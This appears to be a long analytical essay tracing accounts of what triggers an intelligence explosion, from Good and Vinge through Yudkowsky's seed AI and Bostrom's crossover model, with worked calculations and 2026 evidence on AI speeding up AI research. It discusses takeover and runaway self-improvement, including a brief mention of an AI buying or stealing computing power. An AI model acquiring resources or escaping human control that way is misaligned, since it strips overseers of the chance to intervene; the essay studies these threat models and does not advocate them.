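# What sets off an intelligence explosion: the accounts of Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, 1965 to 2014

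## Superhuman intelligence as the trigger: Good and Vinge

An intelligence explosion is a runaway sequence in which machines design more capable machines, which design still more capable ones, and eventually far exceed human intelligence. The trigger is the condition or event after which the sequence proceeds. Four writers proposed triggers between 1965 and 2014. For the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the trigger is the arrival of intelligence greater than any person's. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, it is a "seed AI", a program built to improve itself. For Nick Bostrom, it is a "crossover", after which a system's own work accounts for most of its improvement.

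It matters where the trigger lies because until that point people do the designing and can slow it down or stop it, but afterwards they may have lost the chance. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning of this kind from AI pioneers. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, took the skeptic's side on whether a runaway will happen. But if a runaway is possible, placing the trigger too high is dangerous, because people watching for it would see the sign only after the runaway had begun.

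### Von Neumann and Turing

The idea of a threshold is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures at the University of Illinois on machines that build other machines, later printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He started from an apparent contradiction. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another must generally contain a full description of the product and rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living organisms have, over time, produced descendants far more complicated than themselves.

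Von Neumann's solution was a "critical size". Below it, building is "degenerative", and every product is simpler than its maker. Above it, building can "become explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and can do more. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of elementary parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He was concerned with what he called complication, roughly how difficult and involved an object's operations can be, and did not discuss intelligence.

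In 1951, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. He is quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early thinking about dangers from AI. The passages quoted there include no mechanism by which one machine builds a better one. Von Neumann had described a similar mechanism in 1949, but for a quantity other than intelligence.

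### Good's argument, and its two versions

Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), gave the argument in three sentences. Taken apart, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
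4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The proviso about docility applies only to step 5. An unruly machine could set off the explosion just as well as a docile one, but people could no longer conclude that they can stop inventing. Good also saw that "could design" in step 3 is weaker than "would design". He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

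Steps 1 to 3 are nearly a matter of definition, but the definition is very demanding, since it requires superiority in everything the mind does. Six years earlier, Good had required much less. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, Good (1959) wrote that once someone has designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of say $100 million, people can put it to work designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point.

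Any machine that meets the 1965 condition also meets the 1959 one, because design is among the things it excels at. But a machine that is superb at designing machines and poor at poetry would meet only the 1959 condition, and steps 2 to 4 don't require skill at poetry. The 1965 condition is therefore not necessary for an explosion. Whether it is sufficient depends on step 4, for which Good offered no argument beyond the word "unquestionably".

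In the 1959 wording, "good enough" means good enough to design a better machine, so the only sure way to find out whether a machine qualifies is to watch it succeed. Good suspected that there would be little time to do so. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near "the critical size", a phrase von Neumann also used, and hence that only a very short period would separate having no very good machine from having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favored work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

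### Why build one at all? Good's reply to Bowden

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden argued on British television that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way to produce human brains. Good took this as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

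The factor of two is a guess, and Good gave no derivation. It reflects a belief that cost does not jump just past the human level. If going far beyond that level cost a thousand times as much as reaching it, Bowden's objection would hold for a long while. At double the cost the objection fails, because the value of the result rises far more than the cost. Good estimated that value half in jest. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and priced an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, adding that the sign was uncertain.

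Until such a machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship. The machine would contribute speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person would contribute imagination. He did not think this division would stay fixed. In chess, many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, so much of imagination can itself become routine and pass to the machine. This complicates his account of the trigger, because if mixed teams design the machines that come before the ultraintelligent one, machines are already helping to design better machines before any machine has surpassed people at everything. Good did not say how large that contribution must be before the explosion has begun.

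### Does an explosion follow?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated step 4 to make explicit its premise that a machine more intelligent than people is also better at designing machines. If people build such a machine, it can design a better machine than any they could design, and therefore a better one than itself. Its successor is more intelligent and a better designer still, so it can repeat the step. Enough repetitions produce superintelligence, which Chalmers described as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

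The chain holds only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10 percent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 percent increase at the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

We can see where that leads by giving the starting machine a score of 100 and comparing steady gains of 10 percent with gains that halve each time.

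| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 121.0 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 6 | 177.2 | 121.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the score after *n* generations is 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which passes a hundred times the starting value at the 49th generation. With halving gains, it is 100 × 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never exceeds about 121.4. There is no explosion in the second column, even though every machine designs a better one, as in Good's step 3.

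Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, however. If each gain is 90 percent of the one before, the ceiling rises to about 265. At 98 percent it is roughly 13,000, well past the hundredfold increase that Chalmers used as an illustrative threshold for superintelligence. A critic therefore needs to show that returns shrink quickly, because the argument requires them to hold up for only some dozens of generations. Chalmers himself noted that the thesis need not hold all the way to infinity, or for every possible system. He also warned that such numbers depend on how intelligence is measured. Any scale on which the argument succeeds can almost certainly be converted to another on which it fails, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

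Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but still thought the thesis plausible. He argued that, if anything, a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities should lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 percent in the next generation. As an example, he said that Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person was enough for him to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. He added that even if gains in intelligence run out, a limited gain combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects.

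The Turing comparison shows that a small advantage in ability can bring a large advantage in results when both people face the same problem. In Good's sequence the problem changes, because each machine has to improve on a better predecessor than the last machine did. If the easy improvements are made first, the problem gets harder as the machines get more capable. Whether ability or difficulty rises faster is an empirical question that the Turing comparison does not help answer.

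*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, provides some evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research at the developer Anthropic. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessors found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also found that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and they saw no strong diminishing returns. METR says, however, that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of what it redacted was open to several readings.

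In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separated two conclusions that readers might draw from this. The first is that AI will soon do all of AI research. The second is that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence, which is Good's step 4. Davidson moved strongly toward the first conclusion and only moderately toward the second. He split the feedback loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. Proportionality holds only if a gain carries through all three. The first link looked much stronger to him than before, but his view of the second link changed little, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back later.

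Chalmers's version also broadens the possible trigger, because the argument works for any capacity that amplifies itself. His example is programming. People create systems that program better than people do, those systems create still better programmers, and other abilities improve too, to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. He added that the sequence could in principle start below the human level if a weaker system could improve itself, though he did not find it obvious that such systems will exist. Both remarks support Good's 1959 wording over his 1965 wording.

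### Vinge: any intelligence greater than human

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument and agreed that it captured "the essence of the runaway". His own trigger is broader than Good's. He used Singularity for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing models of the future fail, and he listed four ways it might happen. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

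Only the first of these is Good's machine. The third is close to Good's partnership of people and machines, except that Good placed the partnership before the event and Vinge thought it could be the event itself. Vinge called this route intelligence amplification and thought it very likely much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He remarked that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test. He did not conclude that the Singularity had already happened, so his threshold must be something other than beating people at tests, but he never said exactly what it was.

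Vinge claimed that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap between themselves and humans. The analogy makes a large acceleration plausible, but it does not show that the acceleration is self-reinforcing. Vinge, like Good, assumed that step without arguing for it.

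Vinge distinguished two meanings of "greater than human". A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in quality, which he found hard to describe. As an illustration, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Chalmers made the same distinction when he stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

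In theory, speed alone can nevertheless grow without limit. Chalmers described machines that need two years of their own time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so an unlimited number of doublings would take only four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Physical limits would cut the series short. Even without them, speed would not make up for a failure of proportionality. If each generation's gain in quality is half the last, faster machines only reach the ceiling of 121.4 sooner, just as speeding up the mind of Vinge's dog would still produce only a dog's thoughts.

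Vinge also described how the runaway might never happen. Hardware might level off in the early 2000s because people prove unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would then have very powerful computers but no way to improve them further. He thought this would probably look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress. This is the closest he came to naming the mechanism, and it fits Good's 1959 version well, since in both the runaway depends on whether machines can take over design.

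Ten years later Vinge added what he considered the strongest argument against a Singularity, in notes that appear in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013). Engineers might have the hardware but be unable to organize it, because large software projects are too hard for them. He half-seriously proposed a law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under such a law, each doubling of hardware effectiveness would add the same amount to that maximum, so exponential growth in hardware would produce at most linear growth in what machines can do.

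### The two forecasts in December 2026

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to build, give or take a factor of one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. By 1965 he was more cautious, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He predicted the design more accurately, expecting a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, educated partly by positive and negative reinforcement.

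No machine meets Good's 1965 definition yet. In METR's November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But models' judgment lags behind their coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR had them design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Either shortfall is enough to fail the 1965 definition. Under Good's 1959 account, the weakness at philosophy would not matter, but the weakness at designing evaluations might, because that is part of the work of building a better machine.

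Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still thought the range reasonable. In his abstract he had made a bolder prediction, that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. The 2030 limit is four years away, but even then it may be hard to judge whether he was right, because in his second and third routes the superhuman intelligence consists of people together with their machines. A laboratory whose models have roughly doubled its pace of progress is already doing something its researchers could not do alone, and Vinge gave no test for whether that makes it superhuman.

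## Seed AI: Yudkowsky's account of a machine that improves itself

Good and Vinge thought that whether a machine sets off an intelligence explosion depends on how intelligent it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, focused instead on whether a machine's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself. On his account, a machine could set off an intelligence explosion while still much less intelligent than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

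### Intelligence first, self-improvement second

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is improvement that makes a system better at improving itself further. Yudkowsky announced a draft of the paper in April 2002, but it was first printed in Goertzel and Pennachin's (2007) collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. That is why *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) dates the paper to 2007.

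In Yudkowsky's account, programmers would first have to build a primitive general intelligence, with all the necessary subsystems in place, and could then use whatever intelligence it showed to help build the rest. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Programmers could not plant something simple and wait for it to grow, because a weak AI can understand only small pieces of any complicated system, including its own code. At first it could work only on small parts of itself, using simple measures of performance that the programmers supply.

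Yudkowsky expected the later stages to be unlike any growth seen before. To explain why, he divided a self-improving process into an improver and the stock of material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the stock grows but the improver stays roughly constant. Evolution, which works on a growing stock of genes, is one example, and human culture is another. Knowledge has grown exponentially because having some makes it easier to acquire more, but human brains have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the stock also make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because it would be rewriting the code it thinks with.

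A seed AI would not necessarily grow faster than culture did. Yudkowsky thought its growth might be slower than exponential at first, because it starts out very weak at improving itself, and faster than exponential later. He also said that no known natural process is fully recursive in this way, so there are no precedents to support or undermine his argument.

### Who does the improving

Yudkowsky used the term self-encapsulation for what begins when an AI first improves one of its own components. From then on, that component is partly the AI's work and no longer the programmers' alone. Suppose an AI has rewritten the routine that searches its memory, and the programmers then improve its reasoning. The AI can use its better reasoning to rewrite the search routine again, a second gain that the programmers did not have to make. Whether the second gain leads to a third depends on how much of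 the system the AI has taken over. If it has taken over only a few small components, the effect soon dies out.

Yudkowsky described four stages in the balance between programmers and AI. The first refers to an optimizing compiler, an ordinary program that translates code into faster machine instructions without changing what the code does.

| Stage | What the AI contributes | What the programmers contribute |
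|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most what an optimizing compiler does | All of the design |
| 2 | Improvements to a handful of components, too small to speed up the project much | Nearly all of the progress |
| 3 | A significant amount of improvement, perhaps a large part of the routine work | The creativity behind almost all overall progress |
| 4 | Improvements of roughly the same kind as the programmers' | More than the AI, because they are better at it or have more working time |

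Yudkowsky stopped there on purpose, because his field treated anything further as taboo. He then named the two "obvious" stages that would follow, first one in which the AI contributes roughly as much as the programmers, then one in which it contributes more. Twelve years later, Bostrom would call the boundary between these two stages the crossover.

Yudkowsky also left the last stage off a separate list, which described how far an AI's improvements lead to others. At the highest stage he listed, the AI sometimes becomes intelligent enough to see possible improvements that it could not see before. The omitted stage is open-ended self-improvement, which can continue without human programmers. By the time the AI has made every improvement it can see at its current level, it has become intelligent enough to see the next set.

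An AI might do 80 percent of the work on its next version and still stall without people, if the remaining 20 percent includes a step that it can't do. Another might be able to keep improving itself alone indefinitely, but so slowly that a large team of programmers still does most of the improving. Open-ended self-improvement is a better candidate for Yudkowsky's trigger than doing most of the work, because beyond it progress no longer depends on people. A seed AI might reach that point, but building one would not by itself start an explosion.

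### A threshold below human level, in an unknown place

Yudkowsky argued that an AI might begin to improve on its programmers' work before it matched people in general intelligence. He considered humans poor programmers because they did not evolve for the task, and compared them to a painter without a visual cortex. An AI could have something like a sense organ for code, making it "native" to programming in a way that people are not. Compilers were a modest precedent. A person can sometimes beat a compiler on a short stretch of machine instructions, but hardly anyone tries, because people are slower and get bored.

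Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know at what point an AI would become capable of open-ended self-improvement, or how fast it would progress from there. He thought general intelligence was the best way to reach that point but allowed that it might not be strictly necessary, since evolution had produced intelligence without thinking. An AI might therefore cross the threshold before any broad comparison with people showed that it was close.

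Part of this argument depends on what the AI is made of. If it consists of code that people wrote by hand, skill at programming is close to the skill it needs to improve itself. A natural facility with code helps less if improving the AI mostly means choosing and interpreting experiments.

### The chain-reaction criterion

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. For self-improvement, *k* is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off.

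If all improvements are the same size, one of them sets off *k* more, those set off *k*² more, and so on. The total, counting the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. That comes to 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the total has no limit. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last. A small change in *k* matters much more near 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5, but going from 0.9 to 1 raises it from 10 to infinity.

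Yudkowsky gave an example of a low *k* in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined an optimizing compiler that runs on its own code and becomes 20 percent faster. The extra speed lets it find more optimizations in the same time, so a second pass makes it 24 percent faster than at the start, a third makes it 24.8 percent faster, and the gain levels off at 25 percent. Here *k* is 0.2, and the formula gives the same limit, since 20 percent divided by 0.8 is 25 percent. Chalmers's example of gains that halve with each generation has a *k* of 0.5.

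The value of *k* determines whether growth continues, but not how fast it is. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released after a delay. Without those neutrons, *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,156 rounds in either case, so the difference in speed comes entirely from how long each round lasts.

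The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that if it can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. An AI that needs months to train its successor could therefore have a *k* above 1 and still give people time to react, at least in the early rounds.

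### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Real improvements differ in size and are hard to count. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. The question is whether the returns are large enough to keep the process going, and he sketched three possibilities.

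In the first, which he called an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. An AI that invests work *w* in itself gets back only log(*w*), because good ideas become exponentially harder to find. With base-ten logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3. Reinvesting those 3 raises the return to 3.0013, and the next round adds less than a millionth. In this scenario, engineers could build an AI as capable as von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve little more than one copy.

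The second is "intelligence combustion", with *k* slightly above 1, as in the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI gradually takes over more of the work and growth speeds up, but each system contributes only a small part of that growth. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

Yudkowsky's own view was the third, an "intelligence explosion" with *k* well above 1 and short rounds. He argued from human evolution that large gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more effort, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans also built agriculture, science and computers without being able to use them to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could use its advances to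 improve its own hardware. The evolutionary record is some evidence against a logarithmic law, at least over the range of intelligence that evolution covered, but it is weaker evidence about the range above that, where an AI would have to find its improvements. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

In this third case the explosion begins with the first machine that can keep using gains in its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. It is hard to tell in advance whether a machine will be able to do this. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that his reactor would reach the critical point between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and he inserted control rods before adding the 57th. Yudkowsky said that nobody understands thinking well enough to make a comparable calculation for an AI. Eleven years after the seed AI paper, he still could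 not say where the threshold was.

### Why Engelbart's tools did not explode

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by imagining a company called UberTool that keeps a set of tools to itself and uses them to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. He said Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

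Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do any better than Engelbart had.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive". They helped people type and edit, but the hard creative work still took place in their heads. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing work spent struggling with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20 percent shrinks to 2 percent. The team also depended on the outside world for most of its technology. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent gain in its productivity speeds up that progress by only half a percent.

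Hanson was not persuaded. He asked whether an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why the word "recursive" should apply only to changes in the mind itself. Yudkowsky answered that most gains in office work are irrelevant because people can't reinvest them in making better tools. The distinction is fair, but his percentages were guesses. He was in effect inferring a low *k* from the fact that no explosion had occurred, which explains Engelbart's case but doesn't independently support the theory.

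A second case shows that a closed loop is not enough either. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, solved problems using rules of thumb and could modify those rules, including the ones that governed modification. It became champion of a war game called *Traveller* without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Yet its self-improvement stalled, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people search for ideas efficiently. This agrees with his position in 2002 that self-improvement helps only once there is intelligence to work with. It also makes his theory harder to refute, because he can explain Engelbart's case by a shortage of recursion and EURISKO's by a shortage of insight.

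On either man's explanation, a machine that could supply the thousands of small insights itself would not have to wait for a community of users, unlike Engelbart's team. It would also do the part of the work that the mouse could not.

### From readable code to trained networks

The seed AI Yudkowsky described in 2002 was a program that could read and rewrite its own source code. Today's leading models are neural networks, whose abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training. Nobody can read those numbers as a programmer reads code. Researchers improve the models by changing the data, training methods and hardware, then testing the result. The models have become far more capable without the "self-understanding" in Yudkowsky's definition, which suggests that a loop of self-improvement doesn't require it.

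By 2013 Yudkowsky had broadened his account of self-improvement. An AI could buy or steal more computing power as well as rewrite its own software. Ord defines recursive self-improvement more broadly still, as any case in which AI helps to make better AI. The AI may edit itself or help build a successor, and people may still do almost all of the work. His examples include designing better chips, making training more efficient, and changing the software that surrounds a model.

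AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early case of such a loop. It keeps a collection of programs, has language models propose changes to them, scores the results and builds on the best. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data center scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication routines among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one such routine, used in training its Gemini models, 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of later versions of the models it depends on.

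AlphaEvolve is a weakly self-improving process while it runs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that the method does not train the language models on the problem, so the programs get better while the improver stays the same. The process becomes strongly self-improving only if its results help to produce a better model. People also set up each task. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator that scores the results. AlphaEvolve belongs in Yudkowsky's second stage, since this is very close to what he expected of a young seed AI, which would improve small parts of itself against measures that its programmers provide.

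We can't work out *k* from the 1 percent saving. For *k* to be near 1, the saving would have to lead to another of about the same size. But a model that finishes training slightly sooner is no better at finding faster routines. Taken alone, this loop resembles the compiler that speeds itself up and then has little left to gain.

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic describes a stronger case. If progress there was twice as fast as before, and AI's own research work accounted for most of the acceleration, then AI was responsible for between a quarter and a half of the total pace. If progress was three times as fast, the top of METR's range, the share was between a third and two thirds. These shares reach at least Yudkowsky's third stage, and the upper figures go beyond his fourth. The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace and that the work divides neatly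 into human and machine shares. It does not divide that way when researchers choose the experiments and models carry them out, because neither could have made the progress alone.

Researchers disagree about how far AI is from improving itself without people. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, told Der Spiegel (2026) in June that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans, partly because of how AI systems get their goals. The AI researcher Jeff Clune was more optimistic. He compared the field to image generation a decade earlier, shortly before its results became strikingly realistic, and said that solutions to all the remaining obstacles exist and only need refining. METR's figures can't settle this disagreement about open-ended self-improvement, because an AI that supplies half of a laboratory's progress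 might still stall without the researchers.

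## Crossover, optimization power and recalcitrance: Bostrom's model

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defined the crossover as the point after which a system's improvement is driven mainly by its own actions rather than by other people's work on it. He tied it to a simple equation for the speed of improvement, which allows improvement to either explode or slow down after the crossover.

### Takeoff and its landmarks

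The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom drew it as a rising curve with four landmarks:

1. The human baseline is the ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. The takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches it.
2. At the crossover, the machine's own work becomes the main source of its improvement.
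3. At the civilization baseline, the machine matches the combined intellectual ability of all humanity.
4. Strong superintelligence is a level vastly above that. The takeoff ends here.

Bostrom fixed both baselines at about their 2014 level, but he set no fixed level for the crossover. He puts it second in his chart, but in the text he says only that a system may pass it "sometime during the takeoff phase". He adds in a note that the crossover may be a period in which the machine overtakes its research team at one task after another.

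A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom cared about the speed because it would determine how people could respond. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and try one policy after another. In a moderate one, they would have to rely on the institutions and security systems they already had. A fast one might be over before anyone noticed, and its outcome would depend on earlier preparations. He considered a slow takeoff improbable.

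A machine reaches the human baseline when it matches one adult, and the crossover when it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone working on it. On a project with a thousand engineers, a single machine at the human baseline would be like one more engineer. A machine that was excellent at AI research but poor at most other things could pass the crossover without ever reaching the human baseline, a possibility Bostrom's chart leaves out.

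The crossover is also different from the start of self-improvement, because a machine may be able to do AI research long before it does most of it. Brundage (2015), in his review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, confused the two when he described the crossover as the point at which an AI becomes able to improve itself directly instead of relying mainly on its developers. Yudkowsky's stages keep them separate, since his AI is already improving its own components in stage 2.

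### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's equation is

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, so the left side is the rate at which it grows. *O* is optimization power, the "quality-weighted design effort" that goes into making the system more intelligent. *R* is recalcitrance, or how strongly the system resists improvement. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of growth, and doubling the recalcitrance halves it.

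Bostrom gave no units for these quantities and called the expression "merely qualitative". *R* is whatever results from dividing the effort by the growth, so the equation always balances and no observation could refute it. The researcher Katja Grace marked it "true by definition" in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book (Grace, 2014). A claim about how *O* and *R* change as the system improves could still turn out to be wrong, and *R* can rise and fall along the way. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easily with the corners and edges, gets harder in the middle, and becomes easy again when few pieces are left.

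Bostrom divided *O* into the efforts of the system, the project's staff, and the rest of the world, which contributes advances such as better chips and published computer science. The world's effort counts only if it helps this system. A project in complete isolation gets none, even though it started with computers and educated staff that the world supplied. The crossover comes when the system's effort exceeds the other two combined, and he added that this must hold "across all significant dimensions of improvement".

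In the calculations below, *c* is the total outside effort, from both staff and the world, and is held constant. Bostrom's illustration assumes that the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so its effort equals *I*. Then *O* = *c* + *I*, and the crossover occurs at *I* = *c*.

Both assumptions may make the crossover seem closer than it is. Bostrom expected outside effort to grow once a project looked promising, which would move the crossover further away. And a company that rents out its AI to customers can't use all of it for research. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, models the system's effort as a multiple of its intelligence. If that multiple is a tenth, the system has to reach *I* = 10*c* before it crosses over.

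### Three ways through the crossover

If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, growth is (*c* + *I*)/*k*. Outside effort adds the same amount every month, and the system's own effort adds an amount proportional to its intelligence. Well past the crossover, the system's own effort dominates and growth becomes exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69*k*. Bostrom thought a doubling might take seconds in some scenarios, but a large enough *k* would stretch it to decades.

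Recalcitrance might instead fall as the system becomes more intelligent, so that *R* = *k*/*I*. Growth is then *I*(*c* + *I*)/*k*. Suppose that outside effort alone would double *I* every 12 months, and that the system starts at one tenth of *c*. The system's share of the total effort, *I*/(*c* + *I*), then also doubles every 12 months. It starts at 1/11 and reaches 1/2 at the crossover, a 5.5-fold increase, or 2.46 doublings, which takes about 29.5 months. Outside effort alone would take almost 40 months to bring the system to the same level. One more doubling takes the share to 1, which it can reach only if *I* is infinite, so intelligence diverges exactly 12 months after the crossover.

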